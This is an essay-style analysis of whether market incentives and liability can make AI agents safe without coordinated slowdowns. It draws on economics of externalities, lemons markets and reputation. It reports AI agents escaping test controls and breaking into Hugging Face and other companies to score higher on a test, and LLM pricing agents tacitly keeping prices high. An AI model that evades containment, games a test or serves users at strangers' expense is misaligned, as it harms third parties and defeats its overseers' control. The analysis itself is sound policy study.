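# Can market incentives alone make AI agents safe, without coordinated restraint among developers?

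## The dispute over slowing AI development, and the market argument step by step

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, compete for customers, staff and investment. People inside and outside these companies disagree about how this competition affects safety. Some think each developer will take care out of self-interest, because customers leave a company whose products cause harm and courts make it pay damages. Others think competition also rewards whoever moves fastest, so developers will take too little care unless they slow down together or the law requires them to.

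The disagreement came into the open in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow its progress in making models more capable so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His two reasons were that AI systems had taken on a growing part of the work of building their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face during a test in July. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reported that three of his competitors backed him: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. President Trump did not back the call, arguing that slowing down risked letting China pull ahead, according to Asianet Newsable.

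### Zuckerberg's post and Huang's remarks

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, responded on 15 September in a post on X. The post named no other company, according to the Associated Press report *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026). He wrote that every developer has both "the responsibility and incentive" to go at whatever pace safe training requires, and can do so without waiting for anyone. He made four points, which Asianet Newsable published nearly in full.

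He first argued that people will not want agents that work against them or ignore their instructions, so developers have a "strong natural incentive" to prevent this, and any developer that neglects it "will fall behind". Second, a developer may have to pay for harm its model causes, and will want to avoid that liability. He added that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent by several months for safety and security work without asking rivals to do the same. Third, he said that hiring independent evaluators is already best practice in the industry. Meta uses them in several areas, and "Other labs can just do this too." Finally, he said that Meta has committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people, rather than to a race for AI that improves itself, and he thought other developers could make the same commitment.

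User demand and liability would give a self-interested company a reason to take care. Hiring evaluators and reserving computing power for customers are steps a company might take, but saying that other developers can take them does not explain why they would. The argument therefore depends on pressure from users and courts.

Jensen Huang went further on the same day at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, where Amodei had appeared earlier. Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips developers buy to train their models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, he said that having to choose between speed and safe products was "a false choice". According to TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* (2026), he called safety "job one" but considered it an engineering problem. He said companies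 should run as fast as they can unless they find that a product will not be safe, in which case they should pause and get it right. Stanciuc (2026), in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, quoted him as rejecting new laws and regulations. According to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *AI發展太快？*, he added that the market mechanism already exists and each company need only decide for itself.

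Huang's claim that speed and safety never conflict is stronger than Zuckerberg's argument requires. If it were true, no company would ever have to pause, yet Huang advised companies to pause when a product is not safe. Zuckerberg can admit that care takes time, because his argument requires only that the time be worth spending. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia profits when developers buy more chips, and Anthropic, as Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow.

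### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little supervision. For example, an agent can buy a plane ticket for its user, while a chatbot can only list the flights. An agent's mistakes can therefore cost money or damage property before anyone has checked what it is doing.

Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, explains alignment as the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what humans want, a definition that does not specify which humans. Zuckerberg had already addressed this in Meta's 10 August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, where he defined alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours", within legal and safety limits. This is user alignment, in which the agent does what its user asks and intends.

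Safety is broader than user alignment, because a safe agent causes no serious harm to its user or to anyone else. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers because its user told it to is user-aligned but unsafe. The hospital suffers third-party harm, which is harm to people who did not make, buy or use the agent. Economists call this an external cost.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, capability may grow faster than people can check it. The two camps are closer on this hazard than their dispute suggests. Amodei wants developers to pursue it very carefully, "if at all", and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, called racing towards it one of the riskiest routes to losing control of powerful models, as Asianet Newsable reported.

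### What "alone" excludes

Several things might restrain a developer, and the debate often fails to distinguish them. Market incentives are the gains and losses that come through customers, staff, investors and reputation. Liability is the duty, created by courts and statutes, to pay for harm. A developer shows unilateral restraint when it delays or limits its own work without waiting for rivals. In a coordinated slowdown, several developers limit the pace of capability gains together, by agreement or under a common legal rule. Regulation is the set of rules that a government imposes on developers. These rules need not limit pace, since a law could require only outside testing.

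The distinctions between these approaches are not always sharp. A writer in Lawfare quoted a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Although a single company made that statement, the restraint it describes is coordinated because it depends on what rivals do. Regulation can also work through the market by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others, as Karpf observed, or it can impose a slowdown directly. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quoted Amodei as calling regulation of all the leading American developers the most effective method of pacing, because it also covers developers unwilling to slow down.

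Here, market incentives *alone* means without new regulation or a slowdown coordinated by companies or governments. Developers may still restrain themselves unilaterally, as the incentives should lead them to do, and may choose to hire evaluators.

Read strictly, "alone" excludes liability, because liability comes from law. Without law, a developer that harmed strangers would owe them nothing. But Zuckerberg named liability as one of his two motives, and Wang wrote, in a post quoted by Asianet Newsable, that developers face liability because they will have to operate within the institutions of democratic countries. So neither of them defends the strict version. Huang objected to *new* laws, which does not commit him to it either. The position worth testing is market incentives plus the liability that existing law provides.

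Zuckerberg also has not permanently ruled out coordination. In Meta's August essay, he called government policy necessary and wrote that if self-improving AI gives any indication of harmful behaviour, developers "should coordinate and adjust appropriately". This narrows his disagreement with Amodei, who thinks such indications have already appeared.

### The five premises

Spelled out in full, the market argument needs five premises. Zuckerberg asserted some of them and left others unsaid.

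1. What users reject is what is dangerous.
2. Users can tell a dangerous agent from a safe one.
3. Users who can tell will choose the safer agent.
4. The reward for care exceeds the reward for speed.
5. Liability covers what customers miss.

The conclusion is that each developer will take enough care by itself, so that developers need no joint restraint.

The first premise links user alignment to safety. Users turn away from agents that ignore them or work against them, and the argument requires these to be the same agents that would do serious harm. But when an agent harms a stranger, its user may have no complaint. Zuckerberg's answer to this, which he calls balance of power, does not rely on customers. In Meta's August essay, he wrote that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone has such a system, people will use it to find and fix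 the weak points. This depends on defence keeping up with attack, which user demand does not guarantee.

The same premise also assumes that a model has users. In The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*, Zuckerberg complained about developers that train more advanced models without releasing them. His own argument supports this concern, because customers can't stop buying a model that isn't for sale.

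Users must also be able to tell whether an agent deserves their trust, and early enough for it to matter. Zuckerberg expects the number of users to ensure this. He wrote in August that if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment to individuals' interests. He is inferring quality from adoption, and that inference fails if people also adopt agents that only seem trustworthy.

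A buyer who knows which agent is safer may still choose the other one because it costs less or does more. Zuckerberg holds that people will not adopt agents they do not trust with sensitive details and tasks. In the same essay, he wrote that people "always want to use the most advanced models", or the most advanced at a given cost. Both can be true of a buyer, who may rule out agents below some threshold of trust and then choose among the rest by capability. In that case, demand rewards developers for making agents safe enough to reach the threshold, but not for making them any safer than that.

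Amodei does not deny that the market rewards care, but he disputes that care pays better than speed. He wrote that Anthropic has tried from the beginning to make companies compete on safety and so start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy one developer's safety practices because customers, recruits or the press reward those practices. He fears that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety work because whoever cuts it gains a lead. Felstead (2025) gave the same warning a year earlier in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

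Zuckerberg's own writing is some of the best evidence that developers are under pressure to move fast. In September he wrote that a developer which does not focus on alignment will fall behind. In Meta's August essay he had written that once AI systems can improve themselves, a developer that does not let its system direct substantial computing power to the task "will inherently fall behind", and that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable". These claims are consistent, but he did not compare how far a developer would fall behind by neglecting alignment with how far it would fall behind by holding back self-improvement, and the market argument needs that comparison.

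In August he proposed countering the pull of self-improvement by having Meta, like-minded developers and cloud companies collectively build enough computing power to stay competitive while most of it serves people. It is hard to see how one company could secure that alone, which weakens the suggestion in his post that each developer need only make its own commitment.

Liability can lead a developer to delay a release when market rewards alone would not. Suppose that holding a model back for two months would lose a developer $100 million in sales to faster rivals and gain it $60 million from customers who value the extra care. The developer would release the model if it considered only market incentives in the strict sense. If it also expected the delay to spare it $50 million in damages, it would wait. But it will count those damages only if it believes, when it decides, that somebody could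 make it pay, so even $1 billion of harm to strangers who cannot sue would not change its decision.

Kitson noted that Meta agreed in August to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. But the settlement came long after people had started using both services, so it is better evidence that lawsuits can make a large technology company pay than that the threat of them makes it careful.

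Zuckerberg's phrase "every lab" adds another condition. If one careless company's agents can cause large-scale damage, the premises have to hold for that company too, so it isn't enough for the industry to be careful on average.

### Why the argument appeals

These premises are demanding, but if they hold, the benefits are considerable. Nobody has to negotiate a treaty with China or set up a regulator that understands AI, and no developer has to trust a rival's promises. A coordinated slowdown would depend on such trust, which is why Amodei treats outside assessors with employee-like access as the key to verifying any promise about pace. It would also run into competition law. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warns that opponents could characterise a pact to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main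 American antitrust statute. Developers that take care because it is profitable avoid both problems, since they make no pact and their rivals do not need to monitor them.

The market route does not depend on good intentions. A chief executive who dismisses talk of catastrophe still wants to keep customers and stay out of court. The market route also avoids the suspicion, raised by the investor Michael Burry in the debate that Asianet Newsable covered, that calls for slower development protect the leading companies. And no official has to decide how fast is too fast. Zuckerberg thinks a mistake in that decision could be serious. In Meta's August essay, he warned that a policy that delayed American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead.

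## What users reject, and what harms other people

The first premise of the market argument is that users will reject dangerous agents. For products in general, a result in economics comes close to proving this. If buyers suffer all the harm a product does and know how likely that harm is, competition will produce the efficient level of safety, even if courts never make sellers pay damages. At that level, sellers take every precaution that saves more than it costs, and no others.

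*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) illustrates the result with a chainsaw. A safety guard costs $25 and reduces the user's expected accident losses (the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability) by $100. Suppose a saw without the guard sells for $200 and exposes its owner to $150 of expected losses, so an informed buyer treats it as a $350 saw. With the guard, the price rises to $225 and the expected losses fall to $50, for a total of $275. A seller that leaves the guard off will lose its customers to one that adds it, even if neither seller cares about injuries. Informed buyers would reject a $120 guard that saved the same $100, but that guard wouldn't be worth making because it would cost more than it saved.

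Buyers do react like this when the danger is obvious. After seven people died in 1982 from contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, its market share fell from 35% to 5%. By the end of the year it had recovered only to 24%, after the manufacturer introduced tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons for free Tylenol. Partly because of cases like this, Polinsky and Shavell doubt that lawsuits by injured customers are worth their cost for many widely sold products. In one way they trust the market more than Zuckerberg does, since he relies on liability as well as on customers. But they also rely on safety regulation, which already covers drugs and cars.

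They admit that real buyers are never perfectly informed, so markets will usually supply too little safety. Even if users knew everything about their AI agents, the result would hold only if the harm fell on those users.

### A safeguard that informed buyers refuse

Suppose a safeguard makes an agent check whether it is about to damage someone else's computer system. The safeguard costs $2 per user. It saves that user $1 in expected harm, because the agent sometimes damages the user's own system too, and it saves other people $5.

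The safeguard costs 2 dollars per user and prevents 6 dollars of harm, 1 to the user and 5 to other people, so every agent should have it. But an informed buyer will refuse to pay 2 dollars for a benefit of 1. A developer that includes the safeguard anyway must raise its price or accept a lower profit, while a rival that leaves it out can offer every informed buyer a deal that is better by a dollar. If ten million people use agents without the safeguard, they and the developers save 20 million dollars between them. The users suffer 10 million dollars of extra harm and everyone else suffers 50 million, so society is 40 million dollars worse off.

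More generally, a safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the harm it prevents to users and others combined, but self-interested buyers will pay for it only if it costs less than the harm it prevents to themselves. The market leaves out every safeguard whose cost falls between those two amounts. Better information doesn't change this, because the buyers in the example aren't making a mistake.

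Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion about what they call harm to strangers. A pizza parlour that gives its customers food poisoning will lose business, but one whose delivery vans hit pedestrians probably won't. They infer that market forces will not make firms safer when the people at risk are not customers, and that the case for liability is therefore stronger in those cases. They also point out that if the price of a pizza leaves out the cost of injured pedestrians, people will order too many pizzas. Similarly, people will run an agent for tasks that are worth 3 dollars to them even if each task does 5 dollars of harm to somebody else.

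So it matters how much of the danger from AI agents falls on the people who choose them.

### Which dangerous agents would users reject?

Dangerous behaviour by agents falls into four cases, which give users very different reasons to complain.

| What the agent does | Example | Does this drive users away? |
|---|---|---|
| It disobeys and hurts its user | It deletes files that its user wanted to keep | Yes |
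| It obeys a user who wants to do harm | It breaks into a hospital's computers on request | No, this user would leave if it refused |
| It serves its user well at other people's expense | It keeps a shop's prices high | No, the user gains |
| It does harm during training or testing | It attacks an outside company during a test | It has no customers yet |

The premise clearly applies only when an agent's disobedience hurts the user. Zuckerberg's September post was about agents of this kind, and he is probably right that people will not knowingly keep an agent that ruins their work. But suppose a user tells an agent to book a table at a full restaurant without breaking any rules, and the agent gets the table by cancelling a stranger's reservation. The agent has disobeyed, but it has harmed the stranger rather than the user, who may have no complaint.

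Users who want to do harm will see safeguards as defects. Zuckerberg does not want developers to serve such people, since Meta's definition of alignment includes legal and safety limits. But those limits come from the law and the developer's own decisions, not from customer demand, which may weaken them even if nearly all customers are honest. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. A company's security staff trying to repair such flaws can make requests that look like those of a criminal trying to exploit them. Limits that stop the criminal will therefore sometimes obstruct the security staff, who may then move to a developer with looser limits.

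### Loyal agents that keep prices high

The clearest experimental evidence of agents serving their users at other people's expense comes from pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products. Each firm had its own agent set prices, using a language model that in the main experiment was OpenAI's GPT-4.

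A run lasted 300 rounds. In each round, each agent set a price, then received both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It had the cost of making its product, but no information about how demand depended on price. Nobody told it that its rival was also a machine, and the two agents could not send each other messages. The plain-language instructions made the user's long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperating with the rival.

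In this market a unit costs 1 to make. The paper's demand formula implies that two competing firms would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. The share of potential customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% at the competitive price to about 27% at the monopoly price.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 42 times, 21 with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level. One included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The other repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. This second set led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and combined profits were close to the most a monopolist could earn.

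The agents wrote down plans from one round to the next, and some warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers returned each run to an early round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then chose a higher price. The agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival did, with the cuts fading over several rounds, and to raise their prices after a rival did. Economists have long known that firms can keep prices high in this way without any agreement, because each firm expects a price cut to cost it more later than it gains now.

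In the August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the finding also holds for GPT-5.2, and for markets where the two firms use different kinds of pricing agent. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a related experiment in which agents sold several goods, chose quantities instead of prices, and divided up the market between them.

These are simulations of simple markets, as Fish and colleagues acknowledge. They note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools that use this kind of AI, but this does not show that either tool keeps fares above the competitive level. High prices are also a mild harm compared with what Amodei fears.

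But the experiment shows the difference between user alignment and safety unusually clearly. Each agent successfully did what its user asked. Shoppers paid higher prices as a result, and they had no say in which agent the sellers used. A developer that trained its agents to compete harder would be offering sellers a worse product, at least while their rivals' agents also kept prices high. Sellers therefore have a reason to prefer the harmful agent, whereas buyers in the safeguard example only lacked a reason to pay for other people's safety.

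The sellers needn't intend any of this. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to set prices would lead a seller to collude with others, and the answer was no. A careful seller could get that assurance, use the model in good faith and still overcharge people.

### Heavier cars

Car buyers have made a similar choice for decades, with much more serious results. A heavy vehicle protects the people inside it and endangers the people it hits. White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that for every million cars that drivers replaced with light trucks, such as pickups and SUVs, between 34 and 93 more people died each year in other cars, on foot, or on bicycles and motorcycles. For each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoided, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involved other people. The ratio is uncertain. The working-paper version (White, 2002)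 put it at 2.5, using police reports of crashes from 1995 to 1999. Crash reports show what happens in a collision but not how often each type of vehicle has one, so White had to use other figures for that.

Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds that Kill*, examined more than ten million accident reports from eight American states. They found that an extra 1,000 pounds in the striking vehicle raised the probability of a death in the vehicle it struck by 40 to 50%. They estimated that vehicle weight imposes a total cost on other people of $136 billion a year, or $586 per vehicle. Li (2009), in *Traffic Safety and Vehicle Choice*, estimated that a light truck imposes $2,444 of accident costs on others over its lifetime.

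Anderson and Auffhammer found that heavy vehicles make their own occupants safer by about as much as they make other people less safe, a much more even balance than White found. Part of the difference may be that White compared types of vehicle, so her estimates include the effects of a truck's height and shape as well as its weight. On either estimate, a heavier vehicle protects the family that buys it, while much or all of the added danger falls on strangers.

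The comparison with cars also applies to Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument, in which everyone is safe from superhuman hacking because everyone has an equally strong system. White described an imaginary town with ten crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $25 if one is heavy and one light, and $10 if both are heavy. When everyone drives a light vehicle, crashes cost the town $150 a year. As people switch to heavy vehicles, the total rises to a peak of $190, when 40% of vehicles are heavy, and then falls to $100 when all of them are. In this town, an arms race eventually makes everyone safer, but crashes do more harm along the way.

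American roads do not work like that town. Anderson and Auffhammer found that collisions between two heavy vehicles were no safer on average than collisions between two light ones, so drivers as a group paid for heavier vehicles and gained no safety. AI agents could be better than cars in this respect. A heavy car protects only the people in it, but an agent that finds a flaw in widely used software can help protect all its users, if somebody repairs the flaw before an attacker exploits it. Even if defence eventually wins, as Zuckerberg expects, White's example is a reason to worry about the period when some people have powerful agents and others don't.

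The danger that large vehicles pose to others has since fallen. *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American crash-research group, reports that in 2011–16 people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV weighing over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. By 2017–22 the figure was 20%. IIHS attributes most of the drop to design changes. From 2009, under a voluntary commitment that IIHS had helped to broker, carmakers strengthened their cars and lowered or reshaped the front ends of SUVs and pickups so that they would meet a car's crumple zone instead of riding over it. No law required these changes, but rivals committed to them jointly, so they do not show that customers would have rewarded one carmaker for protecting strangers on its own.

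Weight remained a problem where buyers kept choosing heavy vehicles. The share of new pickups above 4,000 pounds rose from 91% to 97% between the two periods. For those pickups, IIHS found that each additional 500 pounds prevented at most one death among their own drivers per million vehicles a year and caused seven more among drivers of the cars they crashed into. The extra weight therefore gave drivers of the heaviest vehicles almost no added protection while endangering others, which suggests that some of them were mistaken about their own safety.

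### Harm before there are customers

An AI agent can do harm before release, while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The main cause was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally.

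Axios reported that the agents broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in an attempt to score higher on the test. Amodei wrote that the attacks had nothing to do with the agents' assigned task, but conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. The incident supports only part of this forecast. It shows that agents will attack outsiders without being asked, but not that they can already do damage on that scale.

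Amodei wrote that incidents similar to OpenAI's, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He has an interest in making the case for a slowdown, but his admission about Anthropic is more credible because a chief executive has little commercial reason to volunteer his own company's failures.

Customers could not have prevented the July attack by switching to another developer, because the model mainly responsible was not for sale. Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in the test, so in economic terms it was a third party harmed by someone else's activity.

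A defender of the market argument could answer that the same faults would have driven users away later. According to OpenAI, the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks, and few customers would accept that from an agent they had paid for. So a developer has a commercial reason to fix such faults before release. It will also want to protect itself, since the agents compromised OpenAI's own systems as well as other companies'. But these incentives mostly reward a developer for having a reliable product at release, and much less for preventing harm to outsiders before then.

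Market incentives were not enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported, citing OpenAI's own technical report, that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Warning signs are easier to recognise afterwards, and one company's failure does not prove that every developer would have ignored them. The independent analysis also did not cover the earlier weeks, because OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (*OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, Fortune, 2026).

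Harm of this kind may become more important if developers keep their most capable models for themselves. Axios reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. A developer that uses its own agents this way is also the user, so it has good reason to reject agents that damage its work. But its incentive to protect other people is no stronger than any other user's. If AI systems eventually do most of the work of building their successors, the most capable agents could be active for months before any outside customer can refuse them.

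### Business customers and reputation

The best reply to this is that many buyers will have to answer for what their agents do to others. A bank, hospital or airline whose agent leaks a stranger's records may face a lawsuit or a fine. These customers will want agents that are safe for other people, and they have lawyers and security staff to help them choose. Their liability makes harm to strangers a cost to the buyer, so the efficient-safety result starts to apply again.

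This can work even if the law is far from perfect. Suppose the safeguard costs 2 dollars, saves its user 1 and saves others 5. A business will buy it if it expects to pay for more than a fifth of the harm its agent does to others, because its own savings then exceed 2 dollars. If the safeguard cost 4 dollars, the business would have to expect to pay for more than three-fifths. So customers who only sometimes have to pay for harm to others will still demand the cheap precautions, but not all of the expensive ones that are worth having.

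Some officials want businesses to expect this. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who said in May 2026 that a company cannot claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he added. A retailer that heeds this warning has a reason to ask for a pricing agent that competes.

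It will be hard to make retailers pay, though, when their agents have kept prices high without any agreement and the retailers do not know what strategy their agents have learned. Retailers also profit from the high prices, so they will pay for a better-behaved agent only if they expect the penalties to exceed the profit. White made a related argument about cars, that existing traffic laws and liability rules do not force owners of heavy vehicles to take account of the additional danger to others.

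Business demand does the most to protect other people when a solvent company uses an agent openly and the victims can trace the harm. It does less when the users are individuals, who often could not pay for serious damage even if a court ordered them to. Zuckerberg plans to provide personal agents to billions of people. Business demand does nothing to discourage a criminal who does not expect to be caught. It also does not directly protect the victims of an agent that its developer is still testing, although business customers may avoid a developer they come to see as careless.

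That last possibility depends on reputation, which can suffer even when the victims are not customers. Polinsky and Shavell note that large firms especially value a reputation for safety because they sell many products and plan for the long term. But reputation restrains a developer only if the people the developer depends on care about what happens to strangers. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska, in what Polinsky and Shavell call the most serious environmental accident in North American history. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next. Oil prices and seasonal demand affect those figures, so they do not prove that Exxon lost no customers. Still, Exxon's revenue did not collapse as Tylenol's sales did when the victims were people taking the product.

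AI developers may be more exposed than Exxon was, because they depend on a few highly skilled staff who follow these incidents closely. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models, according to Axios. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition about the pace of development. Harm to strangers can therefore make a developer's own staff lose confidence in it, which is a market incentive. However, the signatories asked the American government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, arguing that competitive pressure was too intense for any one company to slow down alone.

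## Whether buyers can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one

The market argument's second premise is that users can find out that an agent is dangerous early enough to choose something else. They need to know this to avoid the agent, even when it harms only them.

Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge some before they pay, such as the colour of a car, and others only after use, such as the taste of a hamburger. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence" for qualities that a buyer cannot judge even after using the product. Car repairs are a standard example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (2001) points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones were worn out. A driver may therefore never learn that the garage did needless work.

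AI agents have qualities of all three kinds. A buyer can see in advance what an agent costs and whether it asks permission before spending money. Most people will notice within days if it ignores their instructions. The premise holds for failings like that. But if an agent sends a copy of a confidential file to the wrong place, or writes a program that works but has a security hole, its user may never find out.

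### Rare failures

Users can also miss a failure because it is rare. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 100,000 tasks, such as sending money to the wrong account. Someone who gives it 2,000 tasks a year has about a 98% chance of seeing no such mistake in that year. With a rival agent that fails a tenth as often, the chance is 99.8%, so users learn almost nothing from a year's experience about which agent is safer. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake by the worse agent, a user would have to give it about 300,000 tasks, which would take 150 years.

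A million such users would meet about 20,000 mistakes a year between them. This is the strongest argument for Zuckerberg's reliance on billions of users, but somebody has to collect the reports and compare them with the number of tasks. A rival agent that has four million users and fails half as often will make 40,000 mistakes a year, so it will probably attract twice as many complaints despite being safer. Developers know how many tasks their agents have run, but users usually don't.

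Pooling experience helps least with disasters that have not happened yet. Suppose that on each task an agent has one chance in 10 billion of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is a dollar per task, or $2,000 a year for someone who runs 2,000 tasks, which few people would knowingly accept. Yet a million such users would have an 82% chance of getting through the year without a disaster, and their honest reviews would then make the agent look much safer than it is.

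### How safe agents could leave the market

Buyers' inability to judge quality also affects what sellers can charge for it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how this can drive good products out of a market.

Suppose a safe agent costs a developer $80 to provide and is worth $100 to a buyer, while an unsafe agent costs $30 and is worth $40. If half the agents on sale are safe and buyers cannot tell which, they will pay at most $70, the average of $100 and $40. Developers would lose money selling safe agents at that price, so they stop offering them. Buyers realise that only unsafe agents are left and will pay no more than $40. A safe agent sold at $90 would have benefited both buyer and developer, but the sale does not happen because the buyer cannot tell that the agent is safe.

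Akerlof's example was a market for used cars whose quality varies evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price, owners will sell only the cars they value below that price, so the average quality on sale is half the price. Buyers value such a car at three-quarters of the price and refuse to pay. No cars are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

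In the example with agents, the outcome depends on what share of them are safe at the start. If more than two-thirds are, buyers will pay more than $80 and safe agents can stay on the market. But developers, unlike the owners of used cars, choose the quality of what they sell. While all agents sell for the same price, a developer can keep an extra $50 on each sale by providing the unsafe kind. Buyers will then trust all agents a little less and pay every developer a little less. Akerlof noted that in such markets the return on good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group.

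Nothing this extreme has happened to AI agents. Buyers can judge much of what they pay for, including how capable an agent is, and they pay more for better ones. Akerlof's reasoning implies that developers of such a product will compete hard on the qualities buyers can see and neglect the rest.

### Reputation as a remedy

A company that wants to sell to the same people next year has a reason not to cheat them this year. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) works out when this reason is strong enough to prevent cheating. Its model leaves out courts, so a cheated buyer can only stop buying. It also assumes that buyers share information perfectly, so if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and nobody trusts the firm again.

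Even under these assumptions, a firm will stay honest only if honesty is more profitable than cheating. A firm that sells at cost has no future profit to lose, so it will take the one-time gain from cheating. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium above cost, and the firm must value the future premiums more than that gain.

In the example, a developer that charges for a safe agent but provides an unsafe one saves $50 per customer per year. If the interest rate is 5% and customers are certain to find out after a year, a price of $82.50, which includes a $2.50 premium, is just enough for reputation to keep the developer honest. The agent is worth $100 to the buyer, so both the buyer and the developer benefit.

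Now suppose that customers have only a probability *d* of finding out in any year. An honest developer that charges a price *P* earns *P* − 80 every year, which at an interest rate *r* is worth (*P* − 80)/*r* today. A dishonest one earns *P* − 30 a year until customers find out, which is worth (*P* − 30)/(*r* + *d*). Honesty pays better when

*P* > 80 + 50*r*/*d*.

If customers have a 10% chance each year of finding out that an agent is unsafe, the price has to exceed $105 to keep the developer honest. But a safe agent is worth only $100 to customers, so they won't buy it at that price. In this example, reputation fails to keep the developer honest whenever the yearly chance of discovery is below 12.5%.

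Klein and Leffler wrote in a footnote that the price premium must be higher if buyers communicate imperfectly, forget, or include newcomers who have not heard about a firm's poor quality. They added that size helps, because the friends and relatives of a large firm's customer are more likely to have bought from it too. This suggests that reputation should work better on the biggest AI developers. It should work well against an agent that often deletes people's files, but much less well against one that leaks their data without leaving a trace.

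A disaster would certainly reach the news, but only after the harm was done. Customers could then punish the developer only by no longer buying from it, so the most it could lose this way is its future profit from those sales. If it expects that profit to be $20 billion, protecting its reputation gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster that does $200 billion of harm than one that does $20 billion.

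Guarantees are another private remedy, but according to FindLaw they usually expire after a set time, so they cover only faults that appear before then.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurant kitchens are a useful comparison because diners can't see into them and often can't tell which meal made them ill. Reputation helps somewhat. *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain gives a restaurant a reason to stay clean, although franchised branches tend to free-ride on the chain's reputation. An article in the magazine *Choices* adds that hygiene tends to be worse in places with many tourists, who are unlikely to return. Klein and Leffler's theory would predict both findings.

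For years, Los Angeles County inspected restaurants without showing customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card for its window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspections, tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the change. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had no relation to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in 5% more than they would have with a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

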